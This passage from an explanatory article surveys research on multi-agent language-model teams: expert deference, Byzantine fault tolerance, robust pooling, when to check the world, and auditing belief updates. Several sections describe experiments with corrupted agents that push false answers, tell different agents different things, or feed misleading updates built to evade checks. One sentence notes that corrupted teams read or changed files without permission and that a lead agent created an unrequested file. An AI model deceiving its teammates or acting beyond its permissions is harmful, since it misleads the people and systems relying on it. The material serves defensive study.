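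In one conversation, the expert explained that the spacesuits already controlled temperature, so a heating unit should stay low in the ranking. Another agent praised the expert's points and then proposed 8th place as a compromise. In the moon task and one of the two other tasks, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises and better when they deferred to the expert more. These are correlations, but they fit the finding that larger teams fell further behind their expert.

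The evidence from standard benchmarks is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Pappu and colleagues formed teams from stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The best-informed model could differ from question to question.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told the expert | Team told the expert | At least one member right |
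|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that were told who the expert was fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of the scores in the last column, which assume that someone always picks the right member. The paper's summary gives their loss as up to 41.1%, but that figure comes from the range for teams that were not told, 6.3% to 41.1%. The teams that were told also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Real teams would not have this hint, because the researchers used the known answers to identify the expert on each question. Teams without the hint did slightly worse than the best single model on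 four benchmarks and much worse on mathematics.

Compromise can also protect a team. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the task, the team's result barely worsened. Averaging could explain this. If three agents rank an item 5th and a saboteur ranks it 15th, the average moves by only two and a half places. A team that learns to follow one member closely gains more from an expert but loses more if it follows the wrong agent.

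### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Saving private answers.* Good evidence supports collecting answers before any discussion, but only if the team goes on using them. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, agents that answered before reading a wrong draft abandoned their right answers about as readily as those that read it first. Writing an answer down doesn't protect it if the agent's final answer replaces it. Shu found a small gain from using votes cast before a debate. Replacing one judge's vote with the result of a small set of software tests corrected 8 of 2,037 combinations of judge and code before the debate and none afterwards. A single vote could have changed ten verdicts before the debate, two after the first round and none after the second.

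*Calibrating confidence.* The pooling example shows that correcting an overconfident agent can reverse a decision. The earlier experiments on exchanging and pooling probabilities also support calibration in practice. Language models seem able to use another agent's track record, too. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record influenced their three models more than a professional title did. Software should supply the record, since an agent could invent its own.

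*Inviting dissent.* In Mansuri and colleagues' tests, telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement and made discussion more useful. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it helps less when agents have already privately adopted the majority's answer.

*Requiring reasons and sources.* An agent can change its answer first and write a reason for the change afterwards. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents after they had read the others' messages but before they wrote any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answers, 65.4% already chose the new answer at that point, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. Gong and colleagues likewise found agents that cited the right evidence and then followed the wrong draft. A general instruction to put evidence first didn't help these agents, but pointing to the exact error in the draft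 did. Software could therefore reject a change of answer unless the agent names a new source or a specific mistake that someone can check. The tests support checking specific errors, but none included the full rule.

More detailed instructions can also help. Xu and colleagues told agents to start from their own knowledge, compare the group's claims with it and justify any change. In groups without roles, this cut the share of right answers that GPT-4o gave up from 46.0% to 17.8%. But the groups in that test always supported a false answer, so a prompt that made the agent ignore everyone would also have scored well. Training an agent only to resist false claims can make it reject correct ones too. A Llama model trained this way lost 38.5% of its right answers even when the group supported them. Adding examples of helpful groups to the training reduced this loss to 1.1% and kept most of the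 resistance to false claims.

Removing doubtful messages can do similar harm. On Gong and colleagues' database task, removing drafts known to be wrong raised accuracy by 10.9 points. On the benchmarks where they tested it, removing correct drafts lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points. A filter would help on the database task only if at least 66% of the drafts it removed were wrong. On a question-answering task where few drafts were wrong, the threshold was 94%.

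*Recording the minority view.* A record lets someone check a dissenting answer later, but deciding when to follow it is hard. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that a model judging a debate is likely to share the majority's mistake. According to Shu's account, a model that read the whole debate was right in only 42.7% of the cases where it overturned the majority, and it lowered accuracy overall. A more cautious trained classifier was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned the majority. The minority view is therefore most useful as a prompt to check the disputed fact. In a team that merges several agents' work, the final agent should copy any unresolved dissent into its report. Mazumder and colleagues leave a similar idea for future work.

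*Hiding identities* has the weakest support. Shu's judges saw anonymous verdicts in random order and still became almost unanimous. Gong et al. found no clear difference when they described a colleague's draft as unverified tool output or removed its label. Hiding identities also removes the track records that would help agents judge one another. To stop agents from deferring to titles, software can hide the titles and keep the track records.

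The most direct remedy for compromise is to make the decision outside the agents' conversation. The other agents can send the expert any evidence it lacks and let it decide, or software can weight the agents' first answers by their records on that kind of question. Pappu and colleagues tested neither arrangement. They tried prompts urging deference, which did not close the gap in the ranking tasks.

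### What to count

A designer can find out which failure is occurring by saving every agent's first, private and final answers on past questions with known solutions.

| Failure | What to count | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive confidence | How often each agent's claims above 95% confidence are true | Far fewer are true than the agent's confidence implies |
| Excessive confidence | Cases in which one confident report reverses the majority of first answers | The reversal is usually wrong |
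| Pressure of numbers | Correct-to-wrong changes, sorted by how many agents disagreed | Losses rise with the number who disagree, even on questions of similar difficulty |
| Pressure of numbers | Public answers that differ from private ones | Agents privately hold the right answer but state the majority's |
| Pressure of numbers | Unanimous wrong answers before and after discussion | They become more common, while accuracy hardly changes |
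| Compromise | The team's accuracy and that of its best member | The team does worse even when it knows who the expert is |
| Compromise | Final answers that lie between the expert's and the others' | They are further from the truth than the expert's answer |

Overall accuracy can hide losses, so the designer should count both the answers that change from right to wrong and those that change from wrong to right. Suppose agents give 60 right answers out of 100 before a discussion. If they then lose 9 of those and correct 12 wrong ones, accuracy rises to 63%, even though they lost 15% of their right answers. More accurate agents have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. If agents start with 80 right answers and lose a tenth of them, they must correct 8 of their 20 wrong answers, or 40%, to keep the same accuracy.

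## Guarding against corrupted agents

The remedies so far mostly assume that agents report what they believe. A corrupted agent may not, and averaging can't cancel an error chosen for its effect the way it cancels independent errors. If 100 thermometers are each off by about 2 degrees in unrelated directions, their average is off by only about 0.2 degrees. But if someone sets one of them to read 500 degrees too high, the average rises by 5 degrees.

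A corrupted agent can also report accurately on routine matters and lie only when the answer is important, so its track record gives little warning. And it can tell different agents different things, so honest agents unknowingly reason from different evidence. Engineers call this unrestricted kind of fault a *Byzantine fault*. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that follow the procedure but make mistakes from agents that may do anything. An agent that receives a wrong answer can't tell which kind of agent sent it, so a defence has to work against both.

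### How many corrupted agents a team can tolerate

The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who imagined generals around an enemy city agreeing on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send conflicting messages. In a team of agents, a procedure for passing on a report should meet two conditions. All honest receivers should end up with the same version of the report, and if the sender is honest, that version should be the one it sent. Lamport and his co-authors proved that with unsigned messages, n agents can meet both conditions despite f corrupted ones only if

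n ≥ 3f + 1

A team therefore needs four agents to tolerate one corrupted agent, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three.

To see why a group of three agents can't tolerate one corrupted member, suppose A sends its camera reading to B and C, which then tell each other what they received.

- *If C is corrupted:* A tells both of them "open", but C tells B that A said "closed".
- *If A is corrupted:* A tells B "open" and C "closed", and C truthfully tells B that A said "closed".

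B receives the same messages whether A is honest or lying. It has to settle on "open" when A is honest, so it will also settle on "open" when A is lying. By the same reasoning, C has to settle on whatever A told it. When A is corrupted, B therefore settles on "open" and C on "closed", although both are honest.

Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each takes the majority of the three versions. If A honestly reports "open" and D lies, B and C each still have two "open" messages and one "closed". If A is corrupted and says "open" to B and C but "closed" to D, all three see the same three versions and settle on "open". Larger teams need more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. Passing on one report takes 9 messages with four agents, one of them possibly corrupted, but 156 with seven agents, two of them possibly corrupted.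 The same limit on corrupted agents applies even if the agents only need to agree approximately.

Signed messages remove the limit. A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether someone has altered it. C can then no longer forge a message from A, and if A signs both "open" and "closed", B and C will discover this when they compare messages. Three agents can then tolerate one corrupted agent, and honest agents can agree however many of the others are corrupted. If one operator runs the whole team, software can achieve much the same by posting each message once in a log that every agent reads. The entries should be unambiguous, though, because language models could interpret a vague one differently. Lamport and colleagues point out a similar problem in hardware, where a faulty device can send a borderline signal along a shared wire that some processors read as 0 and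 others as 1.

### Why honest agents can agree on something false

A signature shows who sent a report but doesn't show that the report is true. If agent A signs a report that the door is open and sends it to everyone while the door is closed, the honest agents will all agree on a falsehood. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) states that its procedures guarantee only that everyone uses the same input, so an important input should come from several separate devices.

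Honest agents can also introduce falsehoods. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes several agents reviewing a request to give an account write access to a live system. Every agent receives the same request, follows the voting procedure and signs its vote, but they approve the request even though it breaks a rule that keeps parts of the system separate. Such mistakes can come from the related models and shared evidence described earlier.

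A voting threshold therefore has to allow for shared mistakes as well as corruption. Suppose ten agents vote, up to two are corrupted, and up to four honest ones might make the same mistake. A false claim could then get six votes, so the threshold must be at least seven. A true claim still gets seven votes and passes if the corrupted agents refuse to support it and one honest agent fails to answer in time. But if five honest agents might share a mistake, the threshold would have to be eight, and the true claim would fail. He and Yu conclude that adding different models helps only if tests show that it makes large shared mistakes less likely.

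### Pooling rules that limit a false report

Suppose four honest agents put the chance that a door is open at 70%, 72%, 75% and 78%, and a corrupted agent reports 1%. Two rules limit the effect of the false report. The *median* is the middle report in sorted order. The *trimmed mean* drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest, where k is the largest number of corrupted agents the team expects. With k = 1, the trimmed mean drops 1% and 78% and averages the other three.

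| Rule | Four honest reports | With the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Geometric mean | 73.9% | 47.8% |
| Multiplicative rule, even prior | 98.5% | 39.2% |
| Median | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.5% | 72.3% |

The median and the trimmed mean both stay between 72% and 75% whatever the corrupted agent reports. In general, if no more than k agents are corrupted, dropping k reports from each end leaves only reports within the range of the honest ones. This protection fails if k is too low. If a second corrupted agent also reported 1%, dropping one report from each end would leave an average of 54.5%.

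Like averaging, both rules give too little confidence when independent agents agree. If the agents have independent evidence and an even prior, the team could instead trim first, then multiply the remaining odds, which gives 18 to 1, or about 95%. This uses most of the honest evidence and still limits how much one corrupted agent can change the result.

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, proved that the trimmed mean has the lowest worst-case regret when experts answer yes or no, the honest ones are equally accurate, and the overlap in their errors is unknown. Regret is a rule's expected absolute error minus that of someone who knows how the honest experts' answers are related and uses only those answers. With ten experts, two of them corrupted, and seven "yes" answers, the trimmed mean drops two "yes" and two "no" answers and reports the share of "yes"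 among the remaining six, 5/6 or 83%.

The result holds only if the share of corrupted experts is small enough. If honest experts are right 80% of the time and the prior is even, the limit is 37.5%. Above that, the rule with the smallest worst-case loss ignores the reports. If the team misjudges the number of corrupted experts, the worst-case loss grows roughly in proportion to the error. In a test with 100 honest image classifiers, a simple majority vote and a randomised version of the trimmed mean were both right about 96% of the time. Teams that use accurate agents on yes-or-no questions may therefore need only a majority vote.

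### When the outlier is right

The same five reports could instead arise because the four agents who report 70% to 78% have only seen an old camera image, while the fifth has just driven a robot to the door and found it closed. In that case, the fifth agent's report of 1% is the best evidence the team has, but both robust rules give it almost no weight.

No rule that uses only the reported numbers can always protect against a single corrupted expert. Guo and Kong consider a group in which one honest expert may know the answer and the others know nothing. If the honest expert does know, a corrupted expert can claim to be equally certain of the opposite. Whoever combines the reports then sees one "certainly yes" and one "certainly no" whichever is true, so the answer that limits the worst-case error is 50%.

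A team with records of past cases can do better than this worst case. If half of its lone outliers turned out to be genuine witnesses, it should put the chance that the door is open at about 37%, halfway between 1% and the honest agents' average. That figure mostly shows that someone should look into the disagreement. Robust pooling suits agents with overlapping observations, such as several cameras on one door, but is a poor choice when a designer has deliberately given each agent different evidence.

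### Tests of agreement among language models

Groups of language models often fail to agree even without a corrupted agent. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Any agent's starting number was an acceptable answer, and no agent had a reason to prefer its own. The groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs (67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller). Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Merely telling the larger model's agents that traitors might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

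Success fell further when one to four corrupted agents joined a group of eight honest ones. The corrupted agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to a wrong one. However, they could not send different messages to different agents, so the test left out one of the hardest kinds of fault.

Software that filters extreme numbers out of the messages can restore agreement. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running a small Llama model. In one test, software removed the six highest and six lowest numbers before each honest agent saw them.

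| Corrupted agents added | Runs with agreement, no trimming | Runs with agreement, trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The trimming worked even though it allowed for more corrupted agents than there were, which is useful because a designer seldom knows the exact number. However, each figure comes from only ten runs, and the corrupted agents pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the trimming. Anand and Pappas note that an agent that stayed among the honest values could evade the trimming. Since any number was acceptable, the test measured agreement and not accuracy. If a team only needs one pooled number, software can calculate the median without the agents having to negotiate.

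Written answers have no highest or lowest value to trim. In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores the other agents' answers, discards a few that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. They tested it on groups with four strong agents, two weaker ones and one corrupted agent that always claimed full confidence. On common-sense questions, when every agent heard every other agent, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. With an earlier method that trusted the confidence agents claimed, it fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. On mathematics, Lee and colleagues' method ended at 54.1% and the earlier one at 42.3%, from similar starting points. The common-sense test had only 30 questions, and the scoring, like the judge in RAPS, is weak on subjects the agent doesn't understand.

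### Tests in which corrupted agents join a debate

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between five GPT-4o agents. After one round, a lead agent read the responses and gave the final answer. When three of the five agents worked together to promote the same wrong answer, the final answer became wrong on 28.3% of the questions that the team had answered correctly without them. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

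These figures are compatible because the lead agent could choose the wrong answer without any honest agent adopting it. In one case, two honest agents correctly named *Avatar* as the highest-grossing film, and three corrupted agents named *Avengers: Endgame*. The debate left the honest agents unsure, but they didn't adopt the false answer. The lead agent then followed the three that agreed. A plain vote would have failed whenever the three stuck to the same false answer, so the lead agent did much better by comparing the evidence behind the answers.

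| Corrupted agents (of five) | How they behaved | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported a set wrong answer | 14.8% |
| 2 | Supported the same wrong answer | 17.0% |
| 3 | Supported the same wrong answer | 28.3% |
| 3 | Chose wrong answers separately | 11.3% |
| 3 | Told different agents different things | 5.7% |

Two or three rounds of debate gave similar results to one round. Stronger models were much harder to mislead. With three corrupted agents working together, teams running GPT-5 lost 6.9% of their right answers, and teams running GPT-6 Astra lost 3.3%. These percentages appear to be based on only 50 to 60 questions each, so the small differences are uncertain.

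Corrupted agents that told different agents different things did the least damage to answers, but their teams read or changed files without permission in 74% of runs, the highest rate. In one such run, the lead agent gave the right answer but also created a file that nobody had asked for. Designers should therefore restrict what agents can do as well as check what they conclude. The lead agent needs the most protection, because the attack succeeded every time that agent was corrupted.

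The earlier ranking experiment with a saboteur suggested that a team can also reduce the effect of a single bad report by compromising, but that compromising reduces its experts' influence too.

### Corrupted messages and planted false knowledge

A fault can lie in the channel between agents rather than in an agent's judgement. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups running seven different models play a coordination game. Each player chose between a joint hunt, which paid the most but only if enough players joined, and a safe option that paid less. Software reversed some players' choices, changing both what the others saw and what counted in the game.

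In groups of five that needed three hunters, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time when software reversed one player's choices and 12% when it reversed four players' choices. With four reversed, the players' original choices would still have produced a successful hunt 78% of the time, so most of the drop came directly from the reversals. If all five players choose to hunt and software reverses three of them, only two hunters remain, whatever the players believe. The agents were also more likely to hunt when more of the earlier reports showed others hunting. The experiment never corrupted the messages alone, so it can't isolate the harm done by false messages. Its results still show why a team should record separately what an agent decided, what the others received and what the system carried out.

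An honest agent may also have false knowledge. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, changed one fact known to one agent in a team of three programming agents, such as which Python function removes duplicates from a list. This barely affected the team's work. Teams running Qwen 2.5 solved 71.5% of tasks without the false fact and 71.0% to 71.7% with it, depending on how the researchers planted it. The teams tended to find solutions that didn't use the disputed fact, but this stopped working when there were too many false facts.

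In AgentCollabBench, by contrast, planted technical claims spread to a sizeable share of other agents' responses. The two findings are compatible because AgentCollabBench measured whether the claims spread, while the other study measured whether the work succeeded. Programmers can also often avoid relying on a false claim by writing the same function differently, but a team that needs to know whether a particular door is open doesn't have that option.

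### Telling a corrupted source from an honest dissenter

When an agent disagrees with everyone else, its report alone doesn't show whether it is corrupted or has seen something the others missed. None of these experiments measured how often a team can tell the difference, and the answer depends mainly on what the team can check:

- *Contradictory messages.* Two signed reports that give different readings for the same observation show that something is wrong with the sender. An honest agent may change its mind, but it can say what changed.
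- *Evidence.* An honest dissenter can usually point to a file, image or tool result that others can open. A corrupted agent may invent one, so the team should get it from the system's own records.
- *A separate observation.* If another device confirms the dissenting report, the team should stop treating the dissenter as a suspect. One failed confirmation is weaker evidence, because the state may have changed or the agent may have made an honest mistake.

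Past accuracy helps identify corrupted agents only if they are wrong often. Suppose 5% of agents are corrupted and always wrong, while honest ones are wrong 10% of the time. The chance that an agent is corrupted is 34% after one checked report turns out wrong, 84% after two in a row, and 98% after three. Excluding an agent after a single mistake would therefore usually remove an honest one.

The team can sometimes guard against a corrupted agent without identifying it, by leaving out each agent's report in turn and repeating the calculation. If the decision stays the same every time, no single agent's report determines it. In the pooling example, leaving out the 1% report raises the multiplicative result from 39% to 98.5%, so the team should examine that report before acting.

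The loading door has too few observers for robust pooling to help. A's reading gives an 80% chance that the door is open, and B's old reading gives 36%. If either device might be corrupted, the team can't tell which one from these two numbers. Adding C's copy of B's reading would make matters worse, because the median of 80%, 36% and 36% is 36%. A third device that observes the door independently would give the team a real majority.

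## When to check the world and when to leave a conflict open

The camera and sensor readings support only a 69% chance that the loading door is open, however long the agents discuss them. Checking the door again could make the team nearly certain, but it takes time or money, so the team has to decide whether it is worth doing.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the team loses 100 points if it acts on a wrong belief about the door. It loses 5 points by sending a robot to look, and the robot is right 99% of the time whatever state the door is in.

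- *Acting now:* the team treats the door as open and is wrong 31% of the time, for an expected loss of 31.
- *Checking first:* the team pays 5 and is then wrong 1% of the time, for an expected total of 6.

More generally, a check pays if

q > c/L + e

where q is the chance that the team's best guess is wrong, c is the cost of the check, L is the cost of a mistake and e is the check's own error rate. Here the right side is 6%, so the team should act without checking only if it is more than 94% sure. If a mistake cost only 10, acting now would lose 3.1 on average and checking would cost 5.1, so the team should just act.

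An inaccurate probability can lead the team to skip a worthwhile check. When the team pooled all three reports as sent, it put the chance that the door was closed at 95%. At that figure, the expected loss from acting appears to be less than 5, so the team would skip the check. But the corrected evidence puts the chance at only 31%, so the true expected loss is 69. Double counting therefore produces a wrong belief and also removes the reason to make the observation that would expose it. To test its calibration, the team can check a small random sample of the cases in which it feels sure enough to act.

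### Choosing what to observe

Decision theorists call the benefit of an observation its *value of information*, an idea from work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an agent should ask its user a question, and the same steps apply to looking at a door:

1. List the possible results of the observation and how probable each one is.
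2. Work out what the team would believe after each result, and which action would then be best.
3. Average the expected losses of those actions, and subtract the average from the expected loss of acting now.
4. Subtract the cost of the observation.

The team makes the observation with the highest net value, then recalculates. If no observation has a positive net value, it acts. The table applies this to the door, assuming that a new reading's net value is its benefit minus 1 and that its errors are unrelated to those in earlier readings.

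| Observation | Expected loss afterwards | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| C reads B's note again | 31 | 1 | 32 |
| A takes another camera reading | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| B takes a fresh sensor reading | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| The robot goes to the door | 1 | 5 | 6 |

An observation that can't change the decision is worth nothing, even if it is informative. If the chance that the door is closed really were 95%, a camera reading of "open" would lower it only to about 84%, so the team would treat the door as closed whatever the camera showed.

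An easy observation can also show whether a harder one is necessary. If sensor readings added nothing to the total, the team could read the sensor first and send the robot only if the reading was "closed". The expected total would then be about 5.2 instead of 6.

A team that judges observations one at a time will undervalue complements, such as the two connectors in the earlier example, where checking only one has no value but checking both settles the question. The team should therefore also calculate the value of checking such pairs together. Teams that keep logs may not have to calculate every value in advance, since *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the value of information from records of past runs.

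### How well language models decide when to check

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities themselves in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. On the guessing and diagnosis tasks, at the highest penalty tested, Gemini scored −0.96 with the method, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. A correct calculation shouldn't lead to a lower average score than asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

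In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) separated estimating probabilities from deciding how to act on them. In their simplest test, one of three boxes held a prize, and each box the model inspected before choosing reduced the prize. Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' reference policy in 94% of games when they gave it the probability that each box held the prize, and in 23% when they didn't. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because the policy depends on those probabilities. But with its reasoning mode off, the model followed the policy in only 20% of games even when it had the probabilities.

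As the paper states it, the policy is to inspect the likeliest box unless its probability exceeds the fraction of the prize that remains after an inspection. This can do worse than choosing a box at once. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, and each inspection leaves 60% of the prize. A player following the policy would inspect, which is worth 0.48 of the prize on average, but choosing the first box at once is worth 0.50.

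Gains on realistic tasks were smaller. When Qwen3-8B could look up a fact before answering, its stated confidence was off by 62 percentage points on average, and a correction fitted to past questions reduced this error to 3 points. Giving the model the corrected confidence figure raised its average score only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a programming task without such figures, the model always ran a test before trying its code, however expensive the test was.

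### When corrections arrive late

Checks are also more useful early. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted errors at the start of a chain of agents that turned raw figures into calculations and then prose. Errors went unnoticed 24.6% of the time at the first handover and 48.3% at the second.

A late correction can even push a group away from the truth. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a group that keeps revising a numerical estimate while a verifier responds to an older version of it. In the simplest case,

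next error = current error − β × (error δ rounds earlier)

where β is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay. Suppose a warehouse holds 100 pallets, the team has believed for some time that it holds 140, and β is 0.5. Without a delay, the estimate moves to 120, 110 and 105. With a delay of three rounds, it moves to 120, 100, 80, 60 and 50, because the verifier is still correcting the old figure after the team has reached the right one. The estimate later climbs to 160, and the swings keep growing.

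The estimate settles only if β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), where δ is the delay in rounds. With no delay, this limit is 2.

| Delay in rounds | Correction strength must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

At a strength of 0.5, instability therefore begins at a delay of three rounds. If messages between the agents are equally late, the agents' influence on each other adds to β, so the correction must be weaker to avoid instability.

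Itkin tested six models on eight numerical questions. Software calculated the delayed correction, and a prompt told the agents to follow it. With a correction strength of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, the estimates went well past the truth in both directions in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Without a delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. Because the software imposed the rule, the test shows that language models can pass on such swings, but not that ordinary fact-checking causes them.

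The June version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) claimed that the effect disappeared on factual questions with checkable answers. It argued that a late correction can push an estimate past the true value, but has nothing to overshoot when a factual answer is already correct. Itkin's September revision no longer supports this claim. The argument holds only if nothing keeps pushing agents back towards error, as misleading information from other agents might. A new test on 400 factual questions did not establish whether delay made errors more or less variable, largely because agents often declined to answer.

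A team can avoid the problem in Itkin's model by having the verifier send what it observed instead of an adjustment. An adjustment such as "Lower your estimate by 20" is wrong as soon as the estimate changes, but "The count was 100 at noon" stays useful however many rounds it takes to arrive, provided the stock hasn't changed.

### Conflicts that nobody can settle yet

Sometimes no available observation settles a conflict, or checking takes more effort than the answer is worth. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested how models handle such conflicts in 541 cases about 40 invented people. Each case gave an assistant a set of stored memories and an ordinary request that left out the fact needed to resolve the conflict. The conflicts came from preferences that depend on the situation, habits that keep changing, or sources that contradict each other.

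In one case, two bank employees say a shop owner has a business account, while a printed summary lists it as personal. A majority vote would choose "business", but the sensible response is to ask the bank for written confirmation. In another, some memories list a patient's dialysis on Tuesdays and Thursdays, while others list it on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. A plan that combines the two schedules is impossible to follow.

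Two judge models scored the responses from 0 to 4 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. All five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged below 15 out of 20. They usually noticed the conflict but gave firmer advice than the evidence justified, and every model scored lowest on asking for missing information. When the memories showed a habit changing, the models recounted the history accurately (about 3.5 out of 4) but scored no more than about 1 on confidence, because they gave advice as if the current habit would last.

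The scoring somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because a response that asks no question scores 0 for asking even if it gives sound advice for every possibility. Still, fixed rules such as trusting the newest memory, the majority or the highest-ranked source can't solve the problem, since they always pick one side. A majority vote also tied in 28% of the cases about preferences.

Yang and colleagues instead had the model choose one of six responses before writing: commit to an answer, give advice for each possibility, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a trial that the user can reverse. They told it to take the least cautious option that the evidence justified, with more caution where mistakes would be serious. This improved the match between confidence and evidence in all three models tested. But Gemini's overall score barely changed, and Gemini still committed to an answer in 40% of the source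 conflicts.

A team can often find an action that is safe whichever claim is true. Suppose the robot is out of service, but a forklift can take a longer route round the back of the warehouse, with a loss of 10. If there is a 69% chance that the loading door is open, the direct route has an expected loss of 31, so the longer route is better. The direct route becomes better only when the team is more than 90% sure that the door is open.

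### Keeping the conflict on record

A team that acts without settling a conflict needs to preserve both claims, because a model that receives only one has no reason to treat it as uncertain. Memory software often loses part of the conflict. When Yang and colleagues passed their cases through four memory systems as conversations, the best preserved the whole conflict 91.7% of the time and the worst 46.2%.

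The record for the door could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the loading door open? |
| First claim | Open: A's camera at 12:10, favouring open by 4 to 1 |
| Second claim | Closed: B's sensor at 12:00, favouring closed by 1.8 to 1 at 12:10 (C repeats this reading) |
| Belief | 69% open at 12:10 |
| Action for now | Send forklifts round the back |
| Reopen when | The robot returns, or either device gives a new reading |

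The belief needs a timestamp because it also goes out of date. With no new reading, a probability of 69% at 12:10 falls to 57% by 12:20. An agent that passes the belief on should send the probability and mark the question as open, so that the next agent doesn't treat it as settled.

The condition for reopening a conflict can also depend on the stakes. At 69%, sending the robot is worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake would exceed about 17. A team that left the question open for a minor task should therefore return to it before a task with higher stakes.

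### Auditing changes of belief

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose software that controls every change to such records. It stores each belief with its strength, uncertainty, evidence, source reliability and a score for how open it is to manipulation. A change goes through three stages:

1. *Propose:* a language model extracts the claim, the evidence and the suggested change from an incoming message.
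2. *Verify:* software checks the source, time and signature, and traces the evidence to its root.
3. *Commit:* the software accepts the change, reduces it, rejects it or puts it in quarantine, where no agent can act on it or pass it on until someone verifies it.

The largest change allowed is

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

where η sets the scale, Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim and r measures pressure in the message, such as urgency or appeals to authority. With η = 1 and u = 0.2, a calm, well-supported correction (Q = 0.9, r = 0.1) can move a belief by 0.65, and an urgent message with weak evidence (Q = 0.3, r = 0.8) by only 0.05.

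The factor 1 − u is questionable because it allows the smallest changes when an agent is most uncertain, which is when good evidence should move it most. An agent with u = 1 could never learn anything. *Belief Engine*, by Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, describes another auditable system that updates beliefs with a log-odds rule, which doesn't by itself have this problem.

In the main test, a GPT-4o-mini agent received misleading or legitimate updates over four rounds. Some misleading updates repeated a single source under several names, and others shifted a belief in small steps.

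| System | Harmful changes accepted (of 240) | Further legitimate changes blocked (of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Trained provenance classifier | 20 | 10 |
| Proposed system without two checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full proposed system | 0 | 0 |

One check detects shared roots, and the other compares a belief's total movement with the total evidence for it. The attacks exploited the weaknesses that these checks look for, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the checks would stop other attacks. Because the researchers removed both checks together, the test also can't show how much each one contributed.

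The system was less reliable at stopping deceptive responses to requests with images, where it reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% while blocking 2.5% of harmless ones. Li and colleagues leave tests of forged provenance and corrupted source registries to future work, and they did not measure whether the accepted beliefs were closer to the truth.
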